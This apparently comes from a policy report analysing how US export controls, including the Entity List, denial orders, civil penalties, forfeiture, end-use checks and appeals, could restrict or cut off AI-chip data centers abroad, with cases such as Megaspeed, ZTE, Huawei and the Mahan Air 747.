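BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires a supplier to get a license whenever a listed company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user of an item that its entry covers. Megaspeed's entry covers every item subject to the EAR, including American-made fans and power supplies that a supplier could normally send to Singapore without a license. License exceptions are almost never available, so a supplier can't rely on the exception for one-for-one replacement parts.

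The entry restricts what others send to Megaspeed. The company may still run the servers it already has, repair them with its own staff and rent them out, subject to the rules on Chinese customers.

According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), American companies may also keep doing some business with a listed company, but BIS warns that every such transaction carries a red flag. A bank may send the company money if the payment isn't connected to an unlawful transaction.

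The Entity List restricts a listed company's sales less than its purchases. Section 744.11 applies when the listed company is a purchaser, consignee or end user, and a seller is none of these. If Megaspeed sold its servers to a Singapore bank, Megaspeed's listing would not require a license for the sale, but the country rule of November 2026 would.

A listing covers a company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, which is presumably why BIS named Megaspeed's subsidiaries one by one. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that automatically extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed entities. It suspended the rule two months later, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, if BIS lists only a parent company, a subsidiary that runs the data center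 can still buy parts unless it is acting as a front for the parent.

### What a denial order adds

BIS publishes the standard wording for denial orders in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 764*. The standard order forbids everyone, not just Americans, from sending the denied company any item subject to the EAR or helping it acquire one that came from the United States.

A denial order also forbids anyone to service equipment the company already owns or controls, if the equipment is subject to the EAR and came from the United States. BIS defines servicing as "installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing". A Malaysian technician who fits a spare board that has been in the company's storeroom for a year would violate the order.

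The ban on servicing uses the words "exported from the United States", which leaves a gap for AI chips because many go straight from Taiwan to the customer. A technician who repairs a server that was never in the United States may be outside the ban unless the repair uses an American part, tool or program, as many repairs probably would. The ban on sending new items does not contain those words, so it covers a replacement chip from Taiwan. BIS could close the servicing gap with a non-standard order. No reported decision appears to address the gap.

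A denial order also makes the machines harder to sell, because nobody may acquire US-exported items from the denied company. The standard terms would therefore hinder a sale even if Washington wanted the chips to go to an owner it trusted more.

### Who decides, and how quickly?

The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to put on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The committee can list a company that has not committed a violation if specific facts suggest that the company's activities are, or could become, contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

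BIS can even list a company because of circumstances outside the company's control. One example in § 744.11 is a host government that persistently prevents BIS from checking how a company uses American goods. If Abu Dhabi refused to let inspectors into a data center, BIS could list the operator even if the operator had done nothing wrong.

A listing takes effect quickly once the committee has decided, because ECRA lets BIS act without notice. The decision itself can take much longer. The Commerce Department, for example, had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

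BIS can also require a license by telling individual suppliers that they need one to ship to a particular company. Two senior officials can give this notice, and they may do it by phone if written notice follows within two working days. BIS could therefore stop most new Nvidia hardware from reaching a data center with a few calls, but a supplier that received no notice would not be bound.

The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement alone decides whether to issue a temporary denial order, and need not give the company a chance to respond first. The order against Emtrasur, a Venezuelan cargo airline, took effect as soon as the official issued it, according to BIS's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* (2024). These orders last up to 180 days and can be renewed, and a BIS rule (2023) allows renewals of up to a year in some circumstances.

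BIS has to show that a temporary denial order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation", although it need not know exactly when the violation would happen. Such an order is therefore a poor response to a diplomatic quarrel. But BIS can seek one against companies and people in friendly countries, as its enforcement office did in 2024 against three aviation companies and two individuals in the UAE. Longer denial orders usually follow a settlement, a criminal conviction or an administrative case.

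| | Entity List (entry covering all items) | Standard denial order |
|---|---|---|
| New chips and parts | Need a license, which BIS usually refuses | Forbidden |
| Outside technicians | Allowed, if they supply nothing subject to the EAR | Forbidden for equipment exported from the United States |
| Buying the company's machines | The listing does not prevent it | Forbidden for equipment exported from the United States |
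| The company running its own machines | Allowed | Unclear |

### May a denied company run its own servers?

A denied company may not take part in "any transaction" involving US-exported items subject to the EAR, or in any other activity subject to the EAR. The standard terms list "using" and "benefiting in any way" among the examples. BIS could argue that a company does both when it runs its servers and rents them out.

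But the wording of a denial order is an awkward fit for servers that are already running. The order bars the company from using or benefiting from a *transaction*, and the company finished buying its servers before the order. Ordinary operation is also not an export, reexport or transfer. On this reading, the order bars the company from new dealings but does not require it to switch anything off.

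BIS's orders against Russian airlines offer some support for the narrower reading. When BIS renewed them, it described flights within Russia as potential violations of General Prohibition Ten. It would have had less reason to cite that rule if the denial orders had clearly forbidden the flights. A cautious operator would still ask BIS before assuming it could keep operating, particularly because violating a denial order is an offense in itself.

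### What would stop reaching the site?

Shipments of replacement chips, complete servers and any other parts made in America would stop first. A Chinese-made fan or pump with little American content may not be subject to the EAR, in which case a Chinese supplier could keep sending it. The operator could probably keep its cooling system running longer than its chips.

Software updates are also items under the EAR, so Nvidia needs a license to send Megaspeed a new version of its proprietary firmware, just as it would for a chip. The EAR exclude most software that the publisher makes available to everyone without restricting further distribution, so the operator could still get Linux and PyTorch. A free download doesn't necessarily qualify, because the publisher may forbid users to pass it on. In practice, a listed company could probably obtain many of these files.

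The servers would keep running on the software they already had. Over time that software would accumulate security flaws the operator couldn't fix, and some new AI models might need newer drivers. Subscription software is a more immediate problem, since the supplier may need an export license to send the next key.

An Entity List entry restricts items, which do not include an engineer's labor. An engineer from the manufacturer could therefore, in principle, replace a part that the listed company already owned. But unpublished repair instructions are usually "technology" subject to the EAR, so the engineer would have to limit what they explained, and few manufacturers would send someone on those terms.

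Cloud services are still mostly outside the EAR, so an American company could continue to host a listed company's email or customer database. But a denial order could bar a firm from managing a data center's servers remotely, since maintenance and testing count as servicing even if nobody visits the site.

### When suppliers leave without having to

Megaspeed's suppliers and landlords have gone further than the rules require. Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, about 17 months before BIS acted, so the BIS listing may have had little effect on Megaspeed's supply of new Nvidia chips.

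The listing had a greater effect on Megaspeed's landlord, DayOne, a data center company based in Singapore. DayOne told lenders that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg story relayed by Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). DayOne began contacting the lenders on November 24, the day after the listing. Speedmatrix was leasing 18 megawatts, enough for about 9,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at two kilowatts each, though it may have been using older chips.

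Renting out floor space and electricity is not an export, so the listing did not require DayOne to end the lease. But DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States, and a tenant on the Entity List is hard to explain to investors. If DayOne ends the lease, the machines will be offline until Speedmatrix finds another building, a shutdown that BIS has no power to order under the Entity List.

Finding another building in Malaysia could be difficult. The Malaysian government advised data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice was not a ban, but few operators are likely to ignore it when they need licenses for their next shipment of chips.

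Suppliers may also stop dealing with companies that BIS has not named. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia held back shipments to those countries while it worked out how to comply with the November rule. Such a pause takes effect quickly, but the US government doesn't control how broad it is or when it ends.

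### How fast would 35,000 chips wear out?

If BIS cut off a cluster the size of Humain's, with 35,000 GB300s and no spares, any estimate of how long it would last would be rough, because operators publish figures on interruptions more often than on chips they have had to replace.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported on 54 days of training with 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips caused 148 unexpected interruptions and faults in their memory caused another 72. If every one of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing chips at about 9 percent a year:

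220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

Many of them surely did not, because a chip often works again after a restart. In a later paper, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2025), Kokolis and colleagues, also at Meta, found 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on one cluster of older A100 chips, or more than two per server each year. If those had all been permanent, hardly any of the cluster would have survived its first couple of years.

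The 9 percent figure in the table is pessimistic, and the 2 and 5 percent figures are assumed alternatives. The table also assumes that GB300s fail at a constant rate, that each failure removes one chip, and that the operator can maintain everything else.

| Permanent losses per year | Working chips after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 34,300 | 32,900 | 31,600 |
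| 5% | 33,300 | 30,000 | 27,100 |
| 9% | 31,900 | 26,400 | 21,800 |

Even in the pessimistic case, the cluster would still have three-quarters of its chips after three years. At the 5 percent rate, 1,750 spares would cover the first year's losses.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that each failure takes only one chip out of service. GB300s come two to a board. If the operator had to retire the whole board each time, a 5 percent failure rate would leave about 21,000 chips after five years instead of 27,100. A broken switch or a coolant leak could also idle a rack of 72 chips until someone fixed it. But the operator could slow the decline by reusing parts from broken machines.

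Very large training runs would suffer earlier than you would expect from these numbers. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions from all causes, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job across all 35,000 chips would stop about every 90 minutes. Meta had its own engineers and the manufacturer's help to find faults and restart quickly. An operator without that help might be unable to keep such a job going, but could still rent out the chips in smaller groups.

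Cutting off spares is therefore a slow way to take computing power from a working cluster.

### ZTE, 2018

BIS has used a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran. As part of the settlement, BIS suspended a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement's terms. BIS activated the order on April 15, 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible.

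On May 9, less than four weeks later, ZTE announced that its main operating activities had ceased. It couldn't make its products without American chips and software, even though the order didn't require it to close its factories. President Trump then intervened on its behalf, and BIS lifted the order on July 13, after ZTE had paid a large fine, put $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

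ZTE used up components every day, so its collapse is a poor guide to how quickly a cluster would stop. Telecoms networks that used ZTE's equipment are a closer comparison, and they generally kept running, though they needed support. On July 2 BIS gave ZTE a month's permission to maintain existing networks, which it would have had little reason to do if they could have run indefinitely without maintenance.

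### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory chip maker in southeastern China, had only recently begun trial production when BIS put it on the Entity List on October 30, 2018. BIS argued that the company's production could threaten American suppliers that the US military relied on.

Within days, news organizations reported that engineers from the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were leaving the site. UMC, the Taiwanese company developing the technology with Jinhua, suspended its work. By January 2019 the Financial Times was reporting that Jinhua planned to halt production in March. Jinhua had expensive machinery, but it could not get the plant into normal production without outside engineers and materials.

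The Jinhua case suggests that the effect of a listing depends heavily on its timing. A company building a GB300 cluster also needs outside specialists to connect the cooling, set up the network and find faulty parts, so a listing halfway through installation could leave it with racks that don't work properly. A listing a year later would probably do less harm, because the company's own staff would know the system much better.

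The comparison still exaggerates the danger to a data center. Like the Korean plants in China, Jinhua needed continuing supplies from abroad, and it also had to adjust hundreds of machines to one another. Winning in court would not necessarily bring the engineers back. In 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua of stealing trade secrets, but the verdict did not take it off the Entity List.

### Huawei's existing networks, 2019 to 2020

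BIS added Huawei to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. Four days later it issued a 90-day temporary general license, which let any supplier help Huawei support networks already operating under existing contracts, including with software updates. The license also covered phones already on the market. BIS extended it several times, partly to give rural American phone companies time to find replacements for their Huawei equipment. It expired on August 13, 2020.

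BIS evidently thought that an immediate cutoff could harm people who merely used the equipment. When the license expired, BIS kept only a narrow permission for security research. But the networks kept working, and some American carriers were still using Huawei equipment years later.

A cluster of Nvidia chips would be more vulnerable than Huawei's networks were. Huawei's customers were not themselves on the Entity List, and Huawei could keep supplying them with its own parts and code. If BIS listed a data center operator, the operator itself would lose access to US parts and code, and the manufacturer that knew how to fix its machines would be American.

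BIS could also issue a temporary license for a data center. If hospitals depended on the data center, for example, BIS might allow repairs and security updates for 90 days while the hospitals moved their computing elsewhere. It would then have to decide whether to let the data center's other customers benefit too.

### Western aircraft in Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began requiring licenses to send aircraft and parts there. On March 18, BIS published a list of about 100 planes that had apparently flown to Russia without a license, and warned that anyone who refueled or repaired them could violate General Prohibition Ten. By August, BIS had named 183 planes. It also issued temporary denial orders against the airlines, starting in April with Aeroflot, Azur Air and Utair.

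The planes kept flying inside Russia. The airlines took parts from some aircraft to repair others and bought more through intermediaries. Reuters found customs records showing that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. In 2025, three years after the original order, the Commerce Department renewed its denial order against Azur Air, citing a pattern of "repeated, ongoing and/or continuous apparent violations".

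The restrictions did make the planes less valuable to the airlines, because they became difficult to maintain properly and risky to fly to countries where someone might enforce American law. Having to keep chips in one country would matter less to a data center, because customers abroad can use them remotely. Chips also don't need the regularly scheduled inspections and replacement parts that keep planes safe to fly.

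Parts might be harder to find for AI servers than for planes. Airlines around the world fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, so there is a large secondhand trade in their parts. Fewer companies deal in components for the newest AI servers, and Nvidia controls much of the supply.

The Russian government also wanted its airlines to keep the planes, so it changed its law to let them register the planes in Russia. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries had no such protection. The day after BIS listed them, the Malaysian government was advising data centers to drop them.

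## Who can be punished, and can the United States seize chips abroad?

BIS can fine a data center operator only for a violation, and revoking a license does not put the operator in violation. An operator that follows the rules afterward owes nothing, and the United States has no grounds for seizing its chips. If someone breaks the rules, for instance by selling chips in Riyadh without a required license, American law allows very large penalties against everyone responsible, including foreigners. Collecting them is much easier if the violator has property in the United States. To seize the chips, the United States needs help from the government of the country where they are installed.

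### How large can the penalty be?

Under ECRA's penalties section (U.S. Code § 4819), a person who willfully commits a violation faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. That fine is minor for a company that deals in AI chips, but a separate sentencing law lets judges fine an offender up to twice what it gained. A convicted company also forfeits the exported goods, its proceeds from the violation and the property it used to commit it.

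Civil fines don't require proof of willfulness, so an exporter can be fined for an honest mistake. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to $374,474, according to eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. That 2025 figure still applies in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price data needed for the next adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains.

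News reports have put the value of 35,000 GB300s at about $1 billion, or roughly $28,600 each. If an exporter shipped all of them without a required license, the maximum civil fine would be:

2 × $1,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000

Splitting the order into 50 shipments of $20 million would produce 50 violations, each with a maximum penalty of $40 million, so the maximum total would stay the same. The fixed sum matters only when a transaction is worth less than about $187,000, the price of six chips.

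It could also matter when a violation involves no obvious transaction. Suppose a license for those 35,000 chips requires monthly reports and the operator files none for a year. At the fixed sum, 12 missed reports could cost about $4.5 million. BIS might argue that the relevant transaction was the original delivery, which would raise the maximum to $2 billion for each report. But the higher maximum is based on the value of the transaction "that is the basis of the violation", and an operator could reasonably reply that the basis was its failure to report. If the operator is right, the fine for ignoring some license conditions is small compared with the value of the chips.

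The next table uses the earlier example of an exporter that had a license to send 10,000 chips to Abu Dhabi and had delivered 6,000 when BIS revoked the license. The assumed price per chip is the same.

| What happens | Who is liable? | Maximum civil fine |
|---|---|---:|
| The operators keep running the 6,000 chips lawfully | Nobody | $0 |
| The exporter ships the other 4,000 anyway | The exporter | $229 million |
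| An operator sells 1,000 chips without a required license | The operator | $57 million |
| The exporter lied in its application, so the license was void | The exporter | $343 million |

Other people could also be liable if they helped with a violation, or knew about it and kept using or servicing the chips.

BIS may impose a civil fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It generally has five years to act. A bill introduced in April 2026 would double that period, according to the Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). The time limit may do little to protect an operator that knows its chips arrived unlawfully, because each further use could be a new violation of General Prohibition Ten with its own five-year period, even after it is too late to punish the smuggler.

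Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that current fines were too low to deter violators, and compared the fixed sum with the roughly $1.2 million available for arms exports. For large shipments of AI chips, the multiplier matters far more than the fixed sum. A bill in Congress, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the fixed sum to $1.2 million and the multiplier to four times the transaction's value. The maximum fine for the $1 billion shipment would then be $4 billion, but only for violations after the bill became law. Legislation to raise fines was still pending in September, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

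### Three owners of the same chips

Suppose a data center in Riyadh contains 10,000 GB300s, worth about $286 million, and the owner sells them to another Saudi company without the required license. The maximum civil fine is $571 million whether the owner is American or foreign, because ECRA covers transfers by both. But enforcement depends heavily on the owner's nationality and assets.

If an American cloud company owns the chips directly, BIS can subpoena its records and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. If the company doesn't pay its fine, the government can try to seize its American bank accounts and buildings. Prosecutors can also charge the employees who arranged the sale, many of whom may live in the United States.

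Even then, the EAR give BIS no general power to order an American company to switch off chips that were lawfully delivered and are being lawfully used. The president might be able to order this under an emergency statute. Otherwise Washington would have to ask, and a company that sells cloud services to the US government might well agree.

If the cloud company owns the chips through a Saudi subsidiary, the subsidiary is liable for the sale as a separate legal person. The parent is also liable if it was involved, because ECRA forbids anyone to "permit, or approve" a violation. BIS would have a weaker case against the parent if the subsidiary had hidden the sale from it. BIS could still subpoena the parent, which would probably have to hand over any of the subsidiary's records it controls.

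The subsidiary must also obey Saudi law. If the Saudi government ordered it to withhold records or keep the machines running, the parent could face conflicting demands from two governments. Chinese companies have had a similar problem since Beijing instructed them to ignore certain US sanctions. A lawyer or adviser quoted by Kharon expected some of these companies to cooperate with their American and European suppliers anyway, but thought the instruction would make cooperation harder.

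The third owner is a Saudi state-backed company. BIS can bring a case and impose the full $571 million fine, but the company has no property in the United States from which to collect it, and foreign courts generally don't enforce another country's fines. Section 762.7 of the EAR requires people abroad who must keep export records to produce them when BIS asks, but it provides for subpoenas only against people in the United States.

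BIS has more influence if the company wants to buy more American chips. For up to two years after imposing a fine, it can make payment a condition of granting a license or keeping one in force. It can also issue a denial order, which would cut the company off from suppliers and many repairs. Executives would have to be careful about traveling to the United States, or to a country that might extradite them. None of this would do much to a company that already had all the chips it wanted and whose managers stayed at home.

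| Owner | What can the US order? | What can it fine? | What can it only request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Records, with a court to enforce the order | The company, with US assets to collect from | That it switch off chips it is using lawfully |
| Its Saudi subsidiary | Records the US parent controls | The subsidiary, and the parent if it was involved | A shutdown, or access that Saudi law forbids |
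| Saudi state-backed company | Records, but with no practical means of enforcement | The company, but probably without collecting | Inspection, a shutdown or surrender of the chips |

### Who has paid?

In February 2026 Applied Materials, a California company that makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about $252 million. One of its customers, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, had been added to the Entity List in 2020. According to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), Applied Materials then sent ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and from there to China, without a license. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 unlawful reexports worth about $126 million. The fine was the maximum allowed, twice the value of those reexports.

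Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. Supply Chain Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action, so the company paid the full civil penalty but faced no criminal charge. Its Korean subsidiary was also a party to the settlement, so routing goods through a foreign subsidiary would not protect an American cloud company or the subsidiary.

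Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, reached a $140 million settlement with BIS and the Justice Department in July 2025 and agreed to plead guilty. According to *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025), BIS's part of the case depended on what Cadence had "reason to know" about its Chinese customers, including what it knew to be highly probable. The same standard applies to data center operators under General Prohibition Ten.

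The case most like a resale between data centers is much smaller. BIS fined Exyte Management, a foreign company in a German group that builds chip plants, $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers of goods within a foreign country to companies on the Entity List. Exyte had good reason to settle, though, because its group also builds plants in the United States.

We can learn little from these cases about owners with no American business, because such companies have less reason to settle and may never appear in BIS's announcements. The cases do suggest that BIS gets its largest fines from companies that need access to the American market. The Applied Materials fine alone was larger than the $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties that Peters reported for all of fiscal year 2025. He also told Congress that his staff was "spread thin", which gives BIS less reason to spend a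 long time pursuing a company it cannot force to pay.

The United States can also prosecute individuals. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. It also confirms a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but announces no charges against the company.

### The Boeing 747 in Argentina

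The United States can sometimes take goods from an owner it cannot fine. In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property itself, so the court does not need power over the owner. The government still has to connect the property to a violation.

The defendant in one such case, filed in 2022, was an American-built Boeing 747. Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under a BIS denial order since 2008, had operated the plane for more than a decade. In October 2021 it transferred the plane to Emtrasur, Venezuela's state-owned cargo airline, through a company in the UAE, without a US license. The buyer had paid about €8 million. Emtrasur then flew the plane to Iran and Russia, also without US permission, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States' Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* (2022).

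The plane landed in Buenos Aires on June 6, 2022, and fuel suppliers refused to serve it because of its links to sanctioned companies. Two days later it left for Uruguay to refuel, but Uruguay would not let it into its airspace. It returned to Buenos Aires, where the Argentine government detained it. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant to Seize Property Subject to Forfeiture* (2022), an FBI agent warned that Argentina might lift its temporary hold "at any time".

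A federal court in Washington issued the warrant on July 19, and in August the Justice Department asked Argentina to seize the plane, which it did. Prosecutors filed the forfeiture complaint on October 20, and the court awarded the plane to the United States on May 3, 2023. Argentina handed it over on February 11, 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Iranian-Owned Boeing Aircraft Successfully Returned to the United States*. Venezuela condemned the transfer, according to Bovenizer's *US completes seizure of 747 sold between Iran and Venezuela* (2024). The whole process took 20 months, even though Argentina cooperated and only one plane was involved.

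The legal basis would extend to AI chips quite easily. Prosecutors relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4820(j), the part of ECRA that makes property seized for export violations subject to forfeiture. They argued that a court in Washington could hear the case because the people involved had failed to get licenses from the Commerce Department, which is in Washington. On that reasoning, the same court could hear a case about servers in Riyadh if someone had sold them without a required license.

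BIS's regulations also authorize its agents to seize property "at any location inside or outside" the United States if they have probable cause to believe it is subject to forfeiture. But § 734.11 directs them to act with due care abroad and, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. American agents could not expect to remove 10,000 chips, or about 139 racks, from a Saudi data center without Saudi permission.

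Getting that permission would be harder than it was in Argentina. The plane belonged to a Venezuelan company and had landed in a third country that was conducting its own terrorism investigation. A state-backed company's servers are usually in its own country, where the government would have to help a foreign power take them from a business it supports. The US denial order against Mahan Air had also been in force for 14 years before this plane reached a country that would seize it, and servers, unlike planes, can stay in one country. Chips are easiest to seize in transit, especially through a country that cooperates with Washington.

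Forfeiture requires a violation, so prosecutors could not seek forfeiture of the 6,000 Abu Dhabi chips just because BIS had revoked the license, even if the host government were willing to help. They could seek forfeiture of smuggled chips, because smuggling is a violation, though a buyer that did not know about the smuggling might be able to defend its ownership in an American court.

### What if inspectors are refused?

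BIS uses end-use checks to find out whether goods are where they should be. It conducts a pre-license check before deciding on an application and a post-shipment verification after delivery. ECRA authorizes both, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who can work with the local authorities.

BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials jointly visited Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The month before, BIS had asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Inspectors can use an American supplier's records to determine how many chips to look for, and BIS can subpoena those records if the supplier refuses to provide them.

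Counting the chips is easier than identifying who uses them from abroad. An inspector can find all 10,000 GB300s in their racks, but to identify the users, BIS needs customer records, which may be in another country or list only a middleman.

If an operator refuses to admit inspectors, BIS cannot force its way in. Before a license is issued, § 750.4(b)(2) lets BIS count a blocked check against the application, even if the host government blocked it. After delivery, the consequences depend partly on the license. If a license condition gives BIS access to the site, refusing access is a violation that can bring a fine and perhaps, under General Prohibition Ten, a ban on using the chips.

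G42 probably has no such duty, but refusing could hurt its chances of having its approval extended. BIS could also put an operator on its Unverified List, which is for companies whose legitimacy it has not been able to confirm. Suppliers can't use license exceptions to ship to a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it before sending goods that require no license.

Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can add a company to the Unverified List if the host government blocks an end-use check for 60 days. If the government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, so the company could lose its American suppliers within months.

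## Can a revocation be challenged in court, or must the government pay for it?

A company that loses its license can ask BIS to reconsider, but it has little chance of persuading a court to restore the license or make the government pay for its losses. Congress exempted export controls from the statute that companies normally use to sue federal agencies, and courts have held that a revocable permit does not create the kind of property right that requires compensation. An order to shut down or hand over installed chips would be easier to challenge, although a foreign owner might not be able to bring the case.

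### Appealing to BIS

Part 756 of the EAR, *Appeals and Judicial Review*, allows any person "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the agency. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice. The appellant makes its case in writing and may ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can refuse.

The Under Secretary has to give written reasons for the decision on an appeal. Since BIS doesn't have to explain a revocation, an appeal may be the exporter's best chance of learning why it lost the license. But the Under Secretary only has to decide within "a reasonable time", and the revocation stays in force until then unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. In the Abu Dhabi example, the exporter could not ship its remaining 4,000 chips while it waited.

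Foreign companies can appeal too, but an operator whose supplier has lost a license may struggle to show that the revocation affected it "directly". Its case would be stronger if the license named it as an end user, and stronger still if BIS had revised the license to give it new duties. An operator that first hears about the revocation from its supplier two months later will also have missed the deadline to appeal.

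Part 756 does not cover every way in which BIS can cut off a data center.

| BIS action | Can the company appeal under part 756? |
|---|---|
| Revoking or revising a license | Yes |
| Taking an approved entity off the UAE list | No, because the list is part of a regulation |
| Adding a company to the Entity List | No, though the company can ask for removal |
| Refusing to remove a company from the Entity List | No |
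| Imposing a fine or denial order | Usually not; other procedures apply |

G42 therefore has weaker appeal rights than a company with an individual license. If BIS removed it from the UAE list, G42 could ask for the regulation to be changed back but would have no right to appeal. If it asked to keep its approval after April 6, 2027, and the Commerce Secretary refused, an appeal to the Under Secretary would mean asking a subordinate to overrule the Secretary.

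### What ECRA leaves to the courts

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people challenge most federal agency decisions in court, for instance because a decision was arbitrary or the agency ignored the evidence. But the APA's judicial review provisions do not apply to functions exercised under ECRA, under the exemption in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), so a licensee can't use the APA to argue that BIS revoked its license for a bad reason.

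In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, urged Congress to repeal the exemption in the export control statute that preceded ECRA. The agency considered the exemption unnecessary for protecting national security, but Congress put a similar one in ECRA in 2018.

Companies can still sue on the ground that BIS acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*). Judge Millett's opinion for the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) sets out the test. FedEx had argued that BIS could not hold it liable for unknowingly helping with export violations. To win, FedEx had to show that Congress had not expressly ruled out all judicial review, that it had no other way to bring its claim, and that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated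 a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The first two points were no longer in dispute, but FedEx failed on the third.

Eleven days later, the same court applied the test to the Entity List in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), in an opinion by Judge Katsas. BIS had listed Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, for using forced labor, an accusation Changji denied. The company pointed out that ECRA tells the Commerce Secretary to list foreign parties under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure. That policy does not mention human rights, although other parts of the statute do.

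Changji's reading of that provision was plausible, but the court relied on ECRA's residual power to take other necessary actions that the law does not prohibit. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and the statute did not forbid BIS from listing companies for abusing them. The court compared the claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt with little chance of success. The court ruled only on a preliminary injunction, but its reasoning makes similar claims unlikely to succeed.

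It is disputed whether BIS can revise a license to add duties after the chips are delivered. An operator could argue that ECRA does not clearly authorize such a revision, but under *Changji* it would probably have to point to something in the statute that clearly forbids it.

Changji also argued that BIS had broken its own regulation by listing the company without "specific and articulable facts". The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own rules could support an ultra vires claim. That would weaken G42's position if BIS insisted that the 2025 license conditions still applied. G42's best argument comes from § 750.7(i), which is a regulation, so a court might never consider it in a suit that G42 brought itself.

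G42 might have a better chance if it waited for BIS to penalize it. At the hearing before any civil fine, G42 could argue that it had broken no condition still in force, and a criminal defendant could argue the same at trial. But the company would have to risk a very large penalty to test that argument, and most companies prefer to settle. FedEx settled two earlier cases with BIS, for $370,000 and $500,000, and each time gave up its right to challenge the settlement in court.

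### Recent cases

No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to rule on BIS's power to revoke or revise a license. The closest Supreme Court decision is *NRC v. Texas* (2025), in which Texas and a private company challenged a federal license for a nuclear waste storage facility. The Court said that it had strictly limited ultra vires review, which covers claims that an agency exceeded its legal authority, partly because litigants could otherwise use it to get around the limits Congress puts on lawsuits. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reported that at least two legal experts thought the ruling might narrow such challenges further.

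A February 2026 Supreme Court decision is more encouraging for challengers. The Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, even though it allows the president to "regulate" imports (Byrnes 2026, *Supreme Court Nulls the Trump Tariffs*). An operator could argue by analogy that the power to control exports and transfers does not include the power to switch off machines. The analogy is limited because the case concerned tariffs under a different statute and did not remove ECRA's exemption from the APA.

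Companies may have more success getting documents. ECRA protects licensing information, but it does not exempt BIS from the Freedom of Information Act as a whole. In October 2025 a federal judge found that BIS had not adequately justified withholding records about its listing of the Chinese memory chip maker YMTC, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). Such records might help a company ask BIS to reconsider a decision, but they don't give the company a right to sue over it.

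Criminal defendants can also seek documents from prosecutors. In a Houston case about smuggled Nvidia chips, a judge ordered the Justice Department to produce private White House communications on China policy, then withdrew the order in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

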